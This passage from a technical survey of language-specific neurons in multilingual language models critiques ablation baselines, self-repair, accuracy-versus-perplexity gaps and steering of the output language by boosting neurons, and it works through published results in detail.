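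A more serious weakness is that random neurons may be less active on the target language. Setting a neuron to zero changes the layer's output in proportion to the neuron's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average neuron's activation is above zero on only about 25% of tokens, so zeroing random neurons may barely change the output. The Chinese and Spanish sets are also concentrated in the last layers, while random sets are spread throughout the model. Part of the difference in measured damage between the language sets and the random sets could therefore come from activity and position instead of language.

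The baseline in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* is stricter because its random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones and were moved by the same number of standard deviations. Moving these random neurons did only about 1% as much damage to the target language as moving the selected ones, and halving the distance reduced that damage from 0.013 to 0.006 nats.

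Even this baseline doesn't equalise the size of the change. The French neurons move by about 1.16 units, or 2.1 standard deviations. A random neuron whose standard deviation is 0.1 would move by only 0.21 units. Ideally, replacing the random neurons would change the residual stream as much as replacing the French neurons does. That effect depends on both the change in activation and the length of the output vector. The mismatch seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference, but it could explain some of it.

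Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons from both the selected and the random sets. In Mistral-7B this is about 459 neurons, and a random 2% sample would otherwise contain about nine of them. Excluding them reduces the damage from removing a random set, which makes the selected neurons look more important by comparison.

Another check is a dose-response curve, which shows how the damage changes as researchers ablate more neurons. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, the curve flattened near the loss of a uniform guess, which makes it hard to interpret. The results for SmolLM3-3B are easier to interpret because its losses rose much less. When the whole selection in the distribution-aware study grew from 3,885 to 12,444 neurons, the average damage from ablating the single-language sets rose only from 1.47 to 1.64 nats. The damage to other languages stayed below 0.02 nats.

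The model is not yet guessing when the damage levels off this early, so a fairly small set of neurons may carry most of the language signal. But the method adds the most selective neurons first. The later ones have more similar activations across languages, so replacing them with averages from other languages changes them less. A better comparison would add neurons of equal selectivity in random order.

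### Compensation by later layers

False information can make a neuron look more important than it is, while the self-repair described earlier can make it look less important. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so would give it an obvious reason to develop backups. They also found that ablating a layer typically affects only a few later layers.

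More recent work suggests that some apparent compensation is part of the model's normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In the OLMo models, it appeared only later in training.

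Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. If a neuron adds 1 unit along some direction, for example, the next layer might normally remove 0.3, leaving 0.7. If we ablate the neuron and let the later layers respond, the next layer no longer removes the 0.3, so the stream loses only 0.7 units. If we hold the later layers at their saved activations, as Quirke and colleagues did to measure the direct effect, the next layer still removes 0.3 and the stream loses the full unit. Ordinary ablation therefore does less damage, even though no backup has taken over. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so it is uncertain how closely single language neurons follow this pattern.

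Later layers can probably compensate for a lost language signal more easily than for a lost stored phrase. Almost every token in a French text is evidence that the text is French, so later layers have many chances to rebuild the signal. A neuron that stores what follows one particular phrase may have fewer substitutes. A small effect from ablating an early French neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron's signal. Ablating neurons in many layers at once leaves the model fewer ways to compensate, so the results are hard to compare with those from single-neuron ablations.

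### General damage in a study of brain alignment

A large ablation can also harm the model so broadly that any further effect is hard to interpret. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, acknowledge this problem in their experiment. They used the activations of six language models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They then set 1% of each model's weights to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became.

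Cui and colleagues ablated individual weights throughout the model's attention and feed-forward layers, so their results aren't directly about language neurons. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the gradients it accumulated during further training on one language. Weights with a high total score across the three languages formed a shared "core", and weights that ranked much higher for one language than for the other two formed that language's set.

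Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%, but it also raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, an increase in loss of 13.2 nats. The ablated model was making confident wrong predictions, because guessing uniformly would give a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and no widely used model has a vocabulary of millions. Cui and colleagues accept that the weaker match with brain activity could partly reflect this general breakdown instead of the loss of something specific that the model shares with the brain. Ablating random weights did less harm, which makes a purely general explanation less likely, but they don't consider this conclusive.

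The language-specific ablations had milder effects, mainly weakening the predictions for native speakers of the matching language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final-layer representations of the three languages stayed in separate clusters, which suggests that the model could still tell the languages apart. But French and Chinese tokens could fall into different clusters simply because they are different tokens, so the separation isn't good evidence that the signal the model uses to choose its predictions was intact.

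Cui and colleagues propose two further controls. One is to vary the share of weights they remove, to see whether the match with brain activity declines before the model breaks down. The other is to compare ablations that remove different weights but harm the model's overall predictions equally.

The second control would be especially useful for language neurons. If ablating the French neurons raises the French loss by 1.2 nats, researchers could ablate other neurons until it rises by the same amount. They could then compare how much probability each ablated model gives to French tokens and how well it chooses among them. If the French neurons mainly signal the language, ablating them should shift more probability to other languages than the matched ablation does.

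## Whether understanding and reasoning fall when the loss rises

A model that has become bad at predicting French text may still understand questions in French. Researchers have tested this by ablating language neurons and then giving the model exam, reading and maths questions. Scores should fall as prediction worsens if the neurons store competence, but may not if they only signal which language is in use. Scores barely changed in some experiments and dropped sharply in others, partly because the tests differ in how much they depend on fluent prediction.

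### How accuracy can hold while perplexity rises

In a multiple-choice test, researchers usually compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options and count the most probable one as its answer. Accuracy therefore depends only on which option comes first, whereas loss depends on the probability itself. An invented question with French options shows the difference:

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the best wrong option | Rise in loss (nats) | Answer |
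|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | Right |
| Every French option loses 90% of its probability | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.30 | Right |
| Only the right option loses probability | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.74 | Wrong |

In the middle row, perplexity on the right option grows tenfold, but the answer doesn't change. The ablated model assigns less probability to French overall but still chooses among French tokens as well as before. A neuron that makes all common French tokens more likely can therefore greatly affect perplexity without affecting multiple-choice accuracy.

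Research on compressing models has found similar gaps. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined pruned models, which have had some parts removed to save memory. On questions where a pruned model could no longer write the right answer but still picked it from a list, the first token of that answer was typically still near the top of the model's predictions, with a median rank of 3.5.

The same rise in perplexity can also come with very different drops in accuracy on different tests. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded models' activations to fewer distinct values. Where this multiplied perplexity by 1.2 to 1.5, the models kept 96% of their accuracy on a test of induction (continuing a repeated pattern) but only 55% on a test of retrieval. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared two ways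 of choosing which attention heads to remove, and found that in models with 7 billion parameters, the method that gave the lower loss could even give the lower accuracy.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution to the output

Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that a neuron's activity in a language doesn't show that the model needs that neuron. They score neurons by how much they contribute to the output, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a score at the output, such as 10, and works backwards. If two neurons contributed 7 and 3 to that score, they receive relevances of 7 and 3. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in the same way, so the total doesn't change from layer to layer. A neuron that is very active but contributes nothing to the output receives no relevance.

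Adding up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text gives one number r per text. Le and Li then calculate the kurtosis of these numbers for each language:

kurtosis = average of (r − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of r and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 98. Le and Li rescale the values within each layer and select neurons with a high kurtosis in the target language.

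This rule may select different neurons than LAPE, the activation-based score, does. In the toy case, the switch D contributes to every German text, so its relevance varies little and its kurtosis need not be high. The store S contributes only to texts that contain "fast", which gives it a high kurtosis. CRANE may therefore select more neurons that hold specific knowledge and fewer that signal the language. But a high kurtosis could also come from a few texts that are unusual for reasons unrelated to vocabulary or grammar.

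Le and Li selected neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of LAPE neurons and random neurons. They tested English with MMLU and Chinese with C-Eval, both sets of exam questions, and Vietnamese with Belebele, a reading comprehension test. All three are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%.

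| Neurons set to zero | English accuracy (%) | Chinese accuracy (%) | Vietnamese accuracy (%) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
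| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

Removing the LAPE neurons barely changed the scores, and removing the Vietnamese ones even raised Vietnamese accuracy by a point. But removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons cut Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%.

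#### How selective the damage is

The last column is a score that Le and Li designed to reward damage to the target language and penalise damage to the others. It combines two ratios:

precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in the target language / original score in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

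Ablating CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and by 10.6 points in English, the next largest drop. Precision is 14.9/25.5, or 0.58, and recall is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40, which gives a combined score of 0.47.

That score is the highest in the table, but most of it comes from the size of the damage. If removing the neurons had lowered all three scores by the same 14.9 points, precision would be 0.5 and LangSpec-F1 would still be 0.44. A high LangSpec-F1 is therefore weak evidence of selectivity unless precision is well above 0.5.

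Removing CRANE's English neurons and removing its Vietnamese neurons also did mostly the same damage. English accuracy fell to 34.8% without the English neurons and 35.2% without the Vietnamese ones, and Chinese accuracy was about the same in both cases. The only clear difference was in Vietnamese, where accuracy fell 5.8 points further when the Vietnamese neurons were removed.

The results look even less favourable when accuracy is measured from the level of guessing. The intact model scored 20.8 points above guessing in English, 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Removing the Vietnamese neurons eliminated about half of that margin in English, two thirds in Chinese and all of it in Vietnamese. With 900 questions, the final Vietnamese score of 22.3% is statistically compatible with guessing. Further damage can't systematically lower the score of a model that is already guessing, so we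 can't tell how much worse its Vietnamese became.

For Chinese, CRANE's neurons scored 0.078 on LangSpec-F1 and random neurons scored 0.153, although Le and Li state that CRANE consistently beats both alternatives. CRANE scored lower because removing its Chinese neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese. Random neurons have no target language, so their scores of up to 0.153 give some idea of how large LangSpec-F1 can be by chance.

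Comparing languages is also difficult because the tests are of different kinds. The English and Chinese exams rely heavily on factual knowledge, while the Vietnamese test, Belebele, supplies a passage that contains the answer. Neurons that help the model use a passage would therefore look specific to Vietnamese in this experiment, even if they worked in every language. Giving the model the same Belebele questions in all three languages would avoid this problem.

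#### The same neurons in a chat model

The clearest sign of selectivity comes from a follow-up test in which Le and Li took the neurons they had found in the base model and set them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a version of that model trained for conversation. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7%, but English only from 47.2% to 44.3% and Chinese from 34.9% to 32.8%. Precision rose to 0.80, but recall fell, so LangSpec-F1 was 0.43, slightly lower than in the base model.

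However, Vietnamese seems easy to damage in this model. Its score also fell more than any other language's when Le and Li removed the English neurons (7.0 points) or the Chinese ones (3.3 points). They don't report results for removing random neurons from the chat model, so part of the 12-point drop could come from general fragility, which would not be surprising for a language that made up less than 0.2% of LLaMA-2's training text.

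### Smaller but more selective drops in newer models

Better evidence that understanding can fall in one language comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. The researchers used models that start further above guessing and tested the same questions in every language. Along with Belebele, they used MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in each language. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced the neurons' activations with their average on other languages:

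| Model and test | LAPE neurons: target language | LAPE neurons: other languages | Neurons chosen by overlap: target language | Neurons chosen by overlap: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 2.75 | 0.07 | 4.94 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 6.96 | 0.88 | 9.44 | 0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Belebele | 2.46 | 0.14 | 5.56 | 0.15 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MGSM | 3.60 | 0.06 | 7.76 | −0.40 |

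The damage is far more selective in Llama-3.1-8B than in LLaMA-2, and even ablating LAPE neurons has a measurable effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Le and Li. Ablating the LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B removes about an eighth of the model's margin above guessing on Belebele. An eighth of the 12-point Vietnamese margin in LLaMA-2 would be 1.5 points, a drop that can easily go undetected with 900 questions. The replacement values also differed, and replacing activations with an average from other languages can do more harm than setting them to zero.

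In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons chosen by overlap raised the loss in the target language more than replacing the LAPE neurons did, and it also lowered accuracy more on both tests. Understanding therefore falls to some extent as the loss rises, but the fall was much smaller. Replacing the overlap neurons more than tripled perplexity on Wikipedia text, while the model kept 78% of its margin above guessing on Belebele.

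The maths problems were more sensitive than the reading test. On MGSM the model has to produce a number, whereas on the reading test it only has to rank the right answer above three others. An error in one step could also make the later steps wrong. The drop in score doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the question, calculated badly or made a mistake while writing its answer.

### Holding neurons at their own-language average

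In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues tried to improve cross-lingual transfer, which means learning a task in one language and performing it in another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in languages where models tend to do worse. During the test, they tried replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with different values, including zero and the neurons' average activation on Wikipedia text in that language.

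None of the replacements consistently helped, and for LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 the gains on the simpler of the two tasks were below half a point. Training only the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. The training results are weak evidence about what the neurons do, because neurons selected for Hindi are mostly inactive on English, so training on English examples may hardly change them.

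The tests that set neurons to zero are more relevant to the two readings. Mondal and colleagues used two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, the model answers a question with words from a given passage. Setting LAPE neurons to zero never lowered XNLI accuracy by more than 1.5 points, even though it clearly raised perplexity. Mondal and colleagues conclude that higher perplexity doesn't translate directly into worse task performance.

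Their XQuAD results don't support this for LAPE neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly, followed by an F1 score for how much of the wording overlaps with the correct answer:

| Model and language | Intact | Neurons at zero | Neurons at their own-language average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 32 (69.2) | 40 (72.9) |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 23 (49.9) | 40 (65.5) |
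| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 33 (63.2) | 10 (62.8) |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 13 (45.0) | 42 (76.8) |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 22 (51.7) | 35 (65.9) |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 14 (53.3) | 24 (74.0) |

Setting the neurons to zero lowered both scores in all six cases. Scores fell less under the other selection rule, which ranks neurons by how often they are strongly active in one language. That rule doesn't compare languages, so it is a poor test of language-selective neurons.

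The last column comes close to the test proposed in the previous section, which keeps the constant language signal and removes variation from word to word. In Vietnamese and Hindi, setting the neurons to zero lowered overlap by 4 to 30 points, whereas setting them to their average for the same language never lowered it by more than 1 point. These neurons seem to have helped mainly by being active at about the right level, as we would expect from a language signal. If each neuron stored continuations for particular words, holding it constant should have done much more harm.

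The results for Chinese were different. In Mistral Nemo, holding the neurons at their Chinese average left the overlap almost intact at 74.0 but halved the number of exact matches. Raising the neurons to their 90th percentile, a value they exceed on only a tenth of Chinese text, reduced exact matches to zero with an overlap of 61.6. The model apparently still found much of the right text but no longer wrote exactly the expected words. In Llama 3.1, the overlap fell as well. Llama 3.1's scores with the neurons at zero are identical to those listed for another replacement, so one of the two may be a copying error.

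There are other reasons to be careful. Holding the activations constant may leave some information about individual words, and a neuron that steadily makes common words more likely would also pass this test. Mondal and colleagues list activation statistics as low as −0.79 for Llama 3.1, although its activation function can't produce values below about −0.28. So they seem to have measured activations before applying this function, which adds some doubt about what the replacements did.

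XQuAD probably suffered more than XNLI because it requires the model to write an answer in the language, while XNLI only requires it to choose one of three labels. A damaged language signal could also make a model write the right answer in the wrong language, which exact matching would mark as wrong. Checking the language of the wrong answers would help distinguish this from a failure to understand.

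### Choosing between two meanings in XWinograd

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* used XWinograd, a test in which a model works out what an ambiguous word, usually a pronoun, refers to. There are two candidates, so guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers suppressed each language's features by subtracting a fixed amount along each feature's direction at every token:

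| Test language | Intact accuracy (%) | Own features suppressed in all layers (%) | Own features suppressed in layers 3 to 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.3 | 52.0 | 80.8 |
| French | 65.1 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Japanese | 60.0 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
| Portuguese | 66.2 | 51.7 | 60.5 |
| Russian | 59.7 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Chinese | 63.9 | 53.0 | 63.7 |

Suppression in all layers lowered accuracy in most languages to near chance, but it also harmed languages other than the target. Suppressing the Japanese features lowered English accuracy from 81.3% to 51.7%. Japanese features are normally inactive on English text, and subtracting them there moves the residual stream to values it may never otherwise reach. General disruption is therefore a more likely explanation for the drop than lost knowledge of Japanese. Yet the same kind of suppression had relatively little effect on perplexity in languages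 other than the target, so a small change in perplexity does not guarantee that a model's other abilities are intact.

The researchers describe the changes from suppressing features only in layers 3 to 13 as negligible and conclude that language-specific features don't reliably affect task performance. This is true of four languages, but Portuguese accuracy fell 5.7 points when its own features were suppressed and changed by less than 1 point when any other language's were. Portuguese accuracy was only 16.2 points above guessing before suppression, so it lost about a third of that margin. The French drop is less convincing. All the French scores are multiples of 1/83, which implies that the test had 83 questions and the drop was just four answers. Suppressing the features in all layers, which should do more harm, left French accuracy unchanged.

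The comparison between accuracy and perplexity is also uneven. For accuracy, the researchers suppressed neurons in the middle layers because they presumed those layers to be less critical, but their main perplexity results come from suppressing neurons in all layers. To show that perplexity can rise while accuracy holds, they would need to measure both under the same suppression.

### Maths problems without the code, English or Chinese neurons

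Armstrong and colleagues tested reasoning with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems in English. They set to zero the same 2% of neurons as in their damage matrices, which had raised the loss on the target text by 1.8 to 3.4 nats on average. The table gives accuracy, with the difference from removing random neurons in brackets:

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
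|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

The problems are in English, so only the English row tests whether reasoning in a language depends on that language's neurons. In Qwen and Mistral, removing the English neurons made almost no difference compared with removing random ones. In Llama, accuracy fell by 13.3 points.

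The code neurons had a much larger effect in all three models, although none of the problems are written in code. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on these neurons. The neurons may instead respond to numbers, symbols and step-by-step structure, which are common in both code and maths. In either case, they do more than signal that a text is code. This was hard to see in the damage matrices, because removing a set of neurons barely changed the average loss on the other kinds of text. Testing on ordinary English prose can therefore miss a function that English maths problems depend on.

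The Chinese result in Llama is harder to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama's training text contained more Chinese mathematics, so its Chinese neurons also learned something about maths, but they presume this without measuring it. They also used only 150 problems, so the 10-point drop amounts to 15 answers, or about two standard errors. With 12 comparisons, at least one difference of that size could plausibly arise by chance. Qwen solved eight more problems with random neurons removed than it did intact, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to sampling variation.

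### Understanding a language and writing it

The results suggest that language-selective neurons do not hold most of a model's knowledge of a language, because Llama-3.1-8B kept more than three quarters of its margin on a reading test after they were ablated. This result and the recovery in Vietnamese and Hindi when neurons return to their normal average favour the detection interpretation, at least for much of the damage.

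The stored-competence reading could still hold in a more limited form. Neurons in the last layers could store the words and endings a model needs to write French, while layers shared by all languages handle most of the understanding. Removing those neurons would raise the loss but barely lower multiple-choice scores, because the options already contain the wording. Scores that hold up after ablation may therefore show that understanding French is separate from writing it, but not whether the removed neurons store knowledge of French or only signal which language to use.

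Tests of grammar could help close this gap. Researchers could give the model pairs of French sentences that differ only in one ending and check whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. A general shift of probability away from French would affect both sentences about equally and mostly cancel out, but lost knowledge of the ending would not. Because a missing signal can also switch off stored grammar, as in the toy case, they would need to repeat the test with the neurons held at their French average. If accuracy fell when the neurons were set to zero but recovered when they were held at the average, the knowledge would probably be stored elsewhere in the model. If accuracy stayed low, the ablated neurons would be more likely to hold some of the grammar.

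## Which language the model writes after neurons are removed or boosted

Most of the tests so far scored either text the model didn't write or answers only a few words long. Researchers have also removed language neurons or raised their activations, then had the model write longer answers to see whether it changes language.

### Removing neurons from the largest LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 open-ended questions in six languages, leaving out maths and coding, and used GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10. They then set each language's neurons to zero and asked again. The table gives the change in the average rating for each language:

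| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
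| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese rating from 4.30 to 2.46. Each language's rating fell most without that language's own neurons, but the damage was less selective than in the perplexity results. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating by 1.62 points and the Spanish one by 1.50. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish ratings by about a point each, slightly more than the Vietnamese one. Small errors may add up in longer answers, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input.

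Tang and colleagues also give a sample answer, since a rating doesn't show what went wrong. The question, in Simplified Chinese, asked the model to imagine being a climber on the summit of Mount Everest and describe its emotions and the view. With the Simplified Chinese neurons set to zero, the model wrote its usual first sentence, but in Traditional characters. It then repeated the sentence in English and went back to Traditional characters to describe the climber's excitement.

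The answer stayed on topic, and the model still produced Chinese words and grammar, since Traditional characters are another way of writing the same language. But the second time the model wrote the mountain's Chinese name, it replaced two characters with the Latin letters "my" and "ma", although it had written the whole name correctly in the first sentence. This is a single example, and the researchers may have picked it because the effect was visible.

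### Boosting neurons to correct the language

LLaMA-2 sometimes answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising a language's neurons to their average activation on that language:

| Measure | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the right language, before | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
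| Share in the right language, after | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rating, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Rating, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

The Indonesian results are the most informative. The intact model answered in Indonesian only 40% of the time, yet its answers' average rating was among the highest. Apparently, its answers were reasonable but often in the wrong language. Boosting the neurons raised the share in Indonesian to 99% and barely changed the rating.

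Each neuron's target value was the same throughout the answer, so it couldn't determine which Indonesian word should come next. The neurons' output still varied somewhat because of the second multiplier described in the first section, but most of the information about which words to use probably came from elsewhere in the model.

The Indonesian ratings also suggest that GPT-4 didn't mark answers down much for being in the wrong language. If so, the fall in the Chinese rating after ablation probably reflects worse answers and not just a change of language.

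In another example, Tang and colleagues combined removal and boosting on a question in Spanish about managing time. They set the Spanish neurons to zero and boosted the Chinese ones, and the model gave a list of sensible tips in fluent Chinese, apart from the opening word, "Time".

### Choosing a language without a prompt

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether neurons can determine the language when the model has no question to answer. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over each text. For every neuron, they ranked all 3,000 texts by this average and calculated its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. For German, this is approximately

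AP = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₅₀₀) / 500

where Pᵢ is the share of German texts among all texts ranked at or above the i-th German one. The value is 1 if every German text comes before all the others, about 0.17 if the order is random and about 0.09 if the German texts all come last.

Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision for German and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose outputs are consistently lower on German than on other languages. They fixed each selected neuron at its median value for German texts while the model wrote. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000, so the larger count must include units outside the usual definition, such as outputs of the attention layers.

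Each model wrote 100 texts from nothing but a start marker. The researchers ran fastText, a program that identifies languages, and counted a text as German if its score for German exceeded 0.5. The table gives the percentage of texts in the intended language, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
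| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

In the two multilingual models, fixing both groups almost always produced text in the intended language. The effect was much weaker in LLaMA-2, which mostly wrote in English.

This measure doesn't require the text to make sense. One Spanish sample from XGLM is a list of South American countries that repeatedly names Paraguay. Fixing the activations of more than about 10,000 neurons made the text worse and eventually incoherent.

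#### Translation into an unnamed language

Translation is a better test of whether the model preserves meaning when its output language changes. Kojima and colleagues told the models to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. On one test set, setting the German neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to fixed values raised the share of German output from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. Doing the same with the French neurons raised the share of French output from 1% to 58% and BLEU from 4.1 to 21.5.

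Fixing the activations of the German neurons pushed XGLM and BLOOM towards German but didn't make them translate well. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch". The share of BLOOM's output in German rose from 0% to 56%, while its BLEU score stayed at 1.3.

When the prompt named German, LLaMA-2 wrote German 96% of the time, and fixing the French neurons produced French in only 3% of cases. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates its own neurons, which offset the fixed ones. Fixing the Chinese neurons, however, made 96% of the translations Chinese even when the prompt asked for Japanese.

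Holding the German neurons at fixed values when the prompt already asked for German lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. The same experiment in Japanese lowered it from 24.3 to 19.7. This is close to the test of holding neurons at their average for the target language. The lost variation was clearly useful, but the model kept about three quarters of its German score and four fifths of its Japanese score without it.

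### Boosting neurons on text in the same language

If a neuron signals French, boosting it on French text should do little harm and might help, while boosting a German neuron on the same text should make the model's predictions worse. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 18 languages and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using neurons chosen by LAPE. To boost a neuron, the researchers averaged its activation over each sentence in its language, then replaced its activation with the highest of these averages.

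Boosting a language's own neurons modestly lowered perplexity in most languages, while boosting another language's neurons tended to raise it. The effect of another language's neurons didn't match how closely the two languages are related. For example, boosting French neurons could lower perplexity on English, but boosting Indonesian neurons didn't lower it on Malay, or vice versa.

The improvement is hard to explain if the neurons mainly store continuations of particular words, as is the recovery that Mondal and colleagues saw in Vietnamese and Hindi. Using the median sentence average instead of the highest gave similar but weaker results. The median is nearly the replacement proposed in the earlier section on ablation methods, and using it apparently did little harm.

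One reservation is that the neurons' output could still vary from word to word, as in LLaMA-2. Another is that the researchers chose the neurons and their values using one part of a text collection and measured perplexity on another part, so the values may suit that collection unusually well.

#### Measuring the shift between two languages

To measure steering, Rahmanisa and colleagues gave the model an incomplete factual statement and compared the probabilities of the same answer in two languages:

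shift = [ln p(target answer) − ln p(source answer)] with the boost − [ln p(target answer) − ln p(source answer)] without it

Their Language Steering Shift is the percentage of statements for which this value is positive. It averaged more than 90% for the best boosts, but a positive value can be tiny, so a model could score 100% without giving any answers in the target language.

On Indonesian statements, setting the English neurons to zero shifted the answers towards English in 84% to 100% of cases in the three small models, even though it should weaken English. A likely reason is that inactive neurons in these models often have slightly negative activations, so setting them to zero boosts them slightly, and the measure is sensitive enough to detect this.

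In translation tests on the larger SeaLLMs model, which was built for Southeast Asian languages, boosting the French neurons raised BLEU from 0.3 to 25.0 when the prompt didn't name the target language. Naming French without the boost gave 30.5, and doing both gave 29.1. Boosting the neurons therefore had much the same effect as telling the model which language to use, and added nothing when the prompt already named it. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, however, the boost raised the French score only from 0.6 to 4.5, compared with 41.9 when the prompt named French.

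### Forcing and suppressing languages in Llama 3.1

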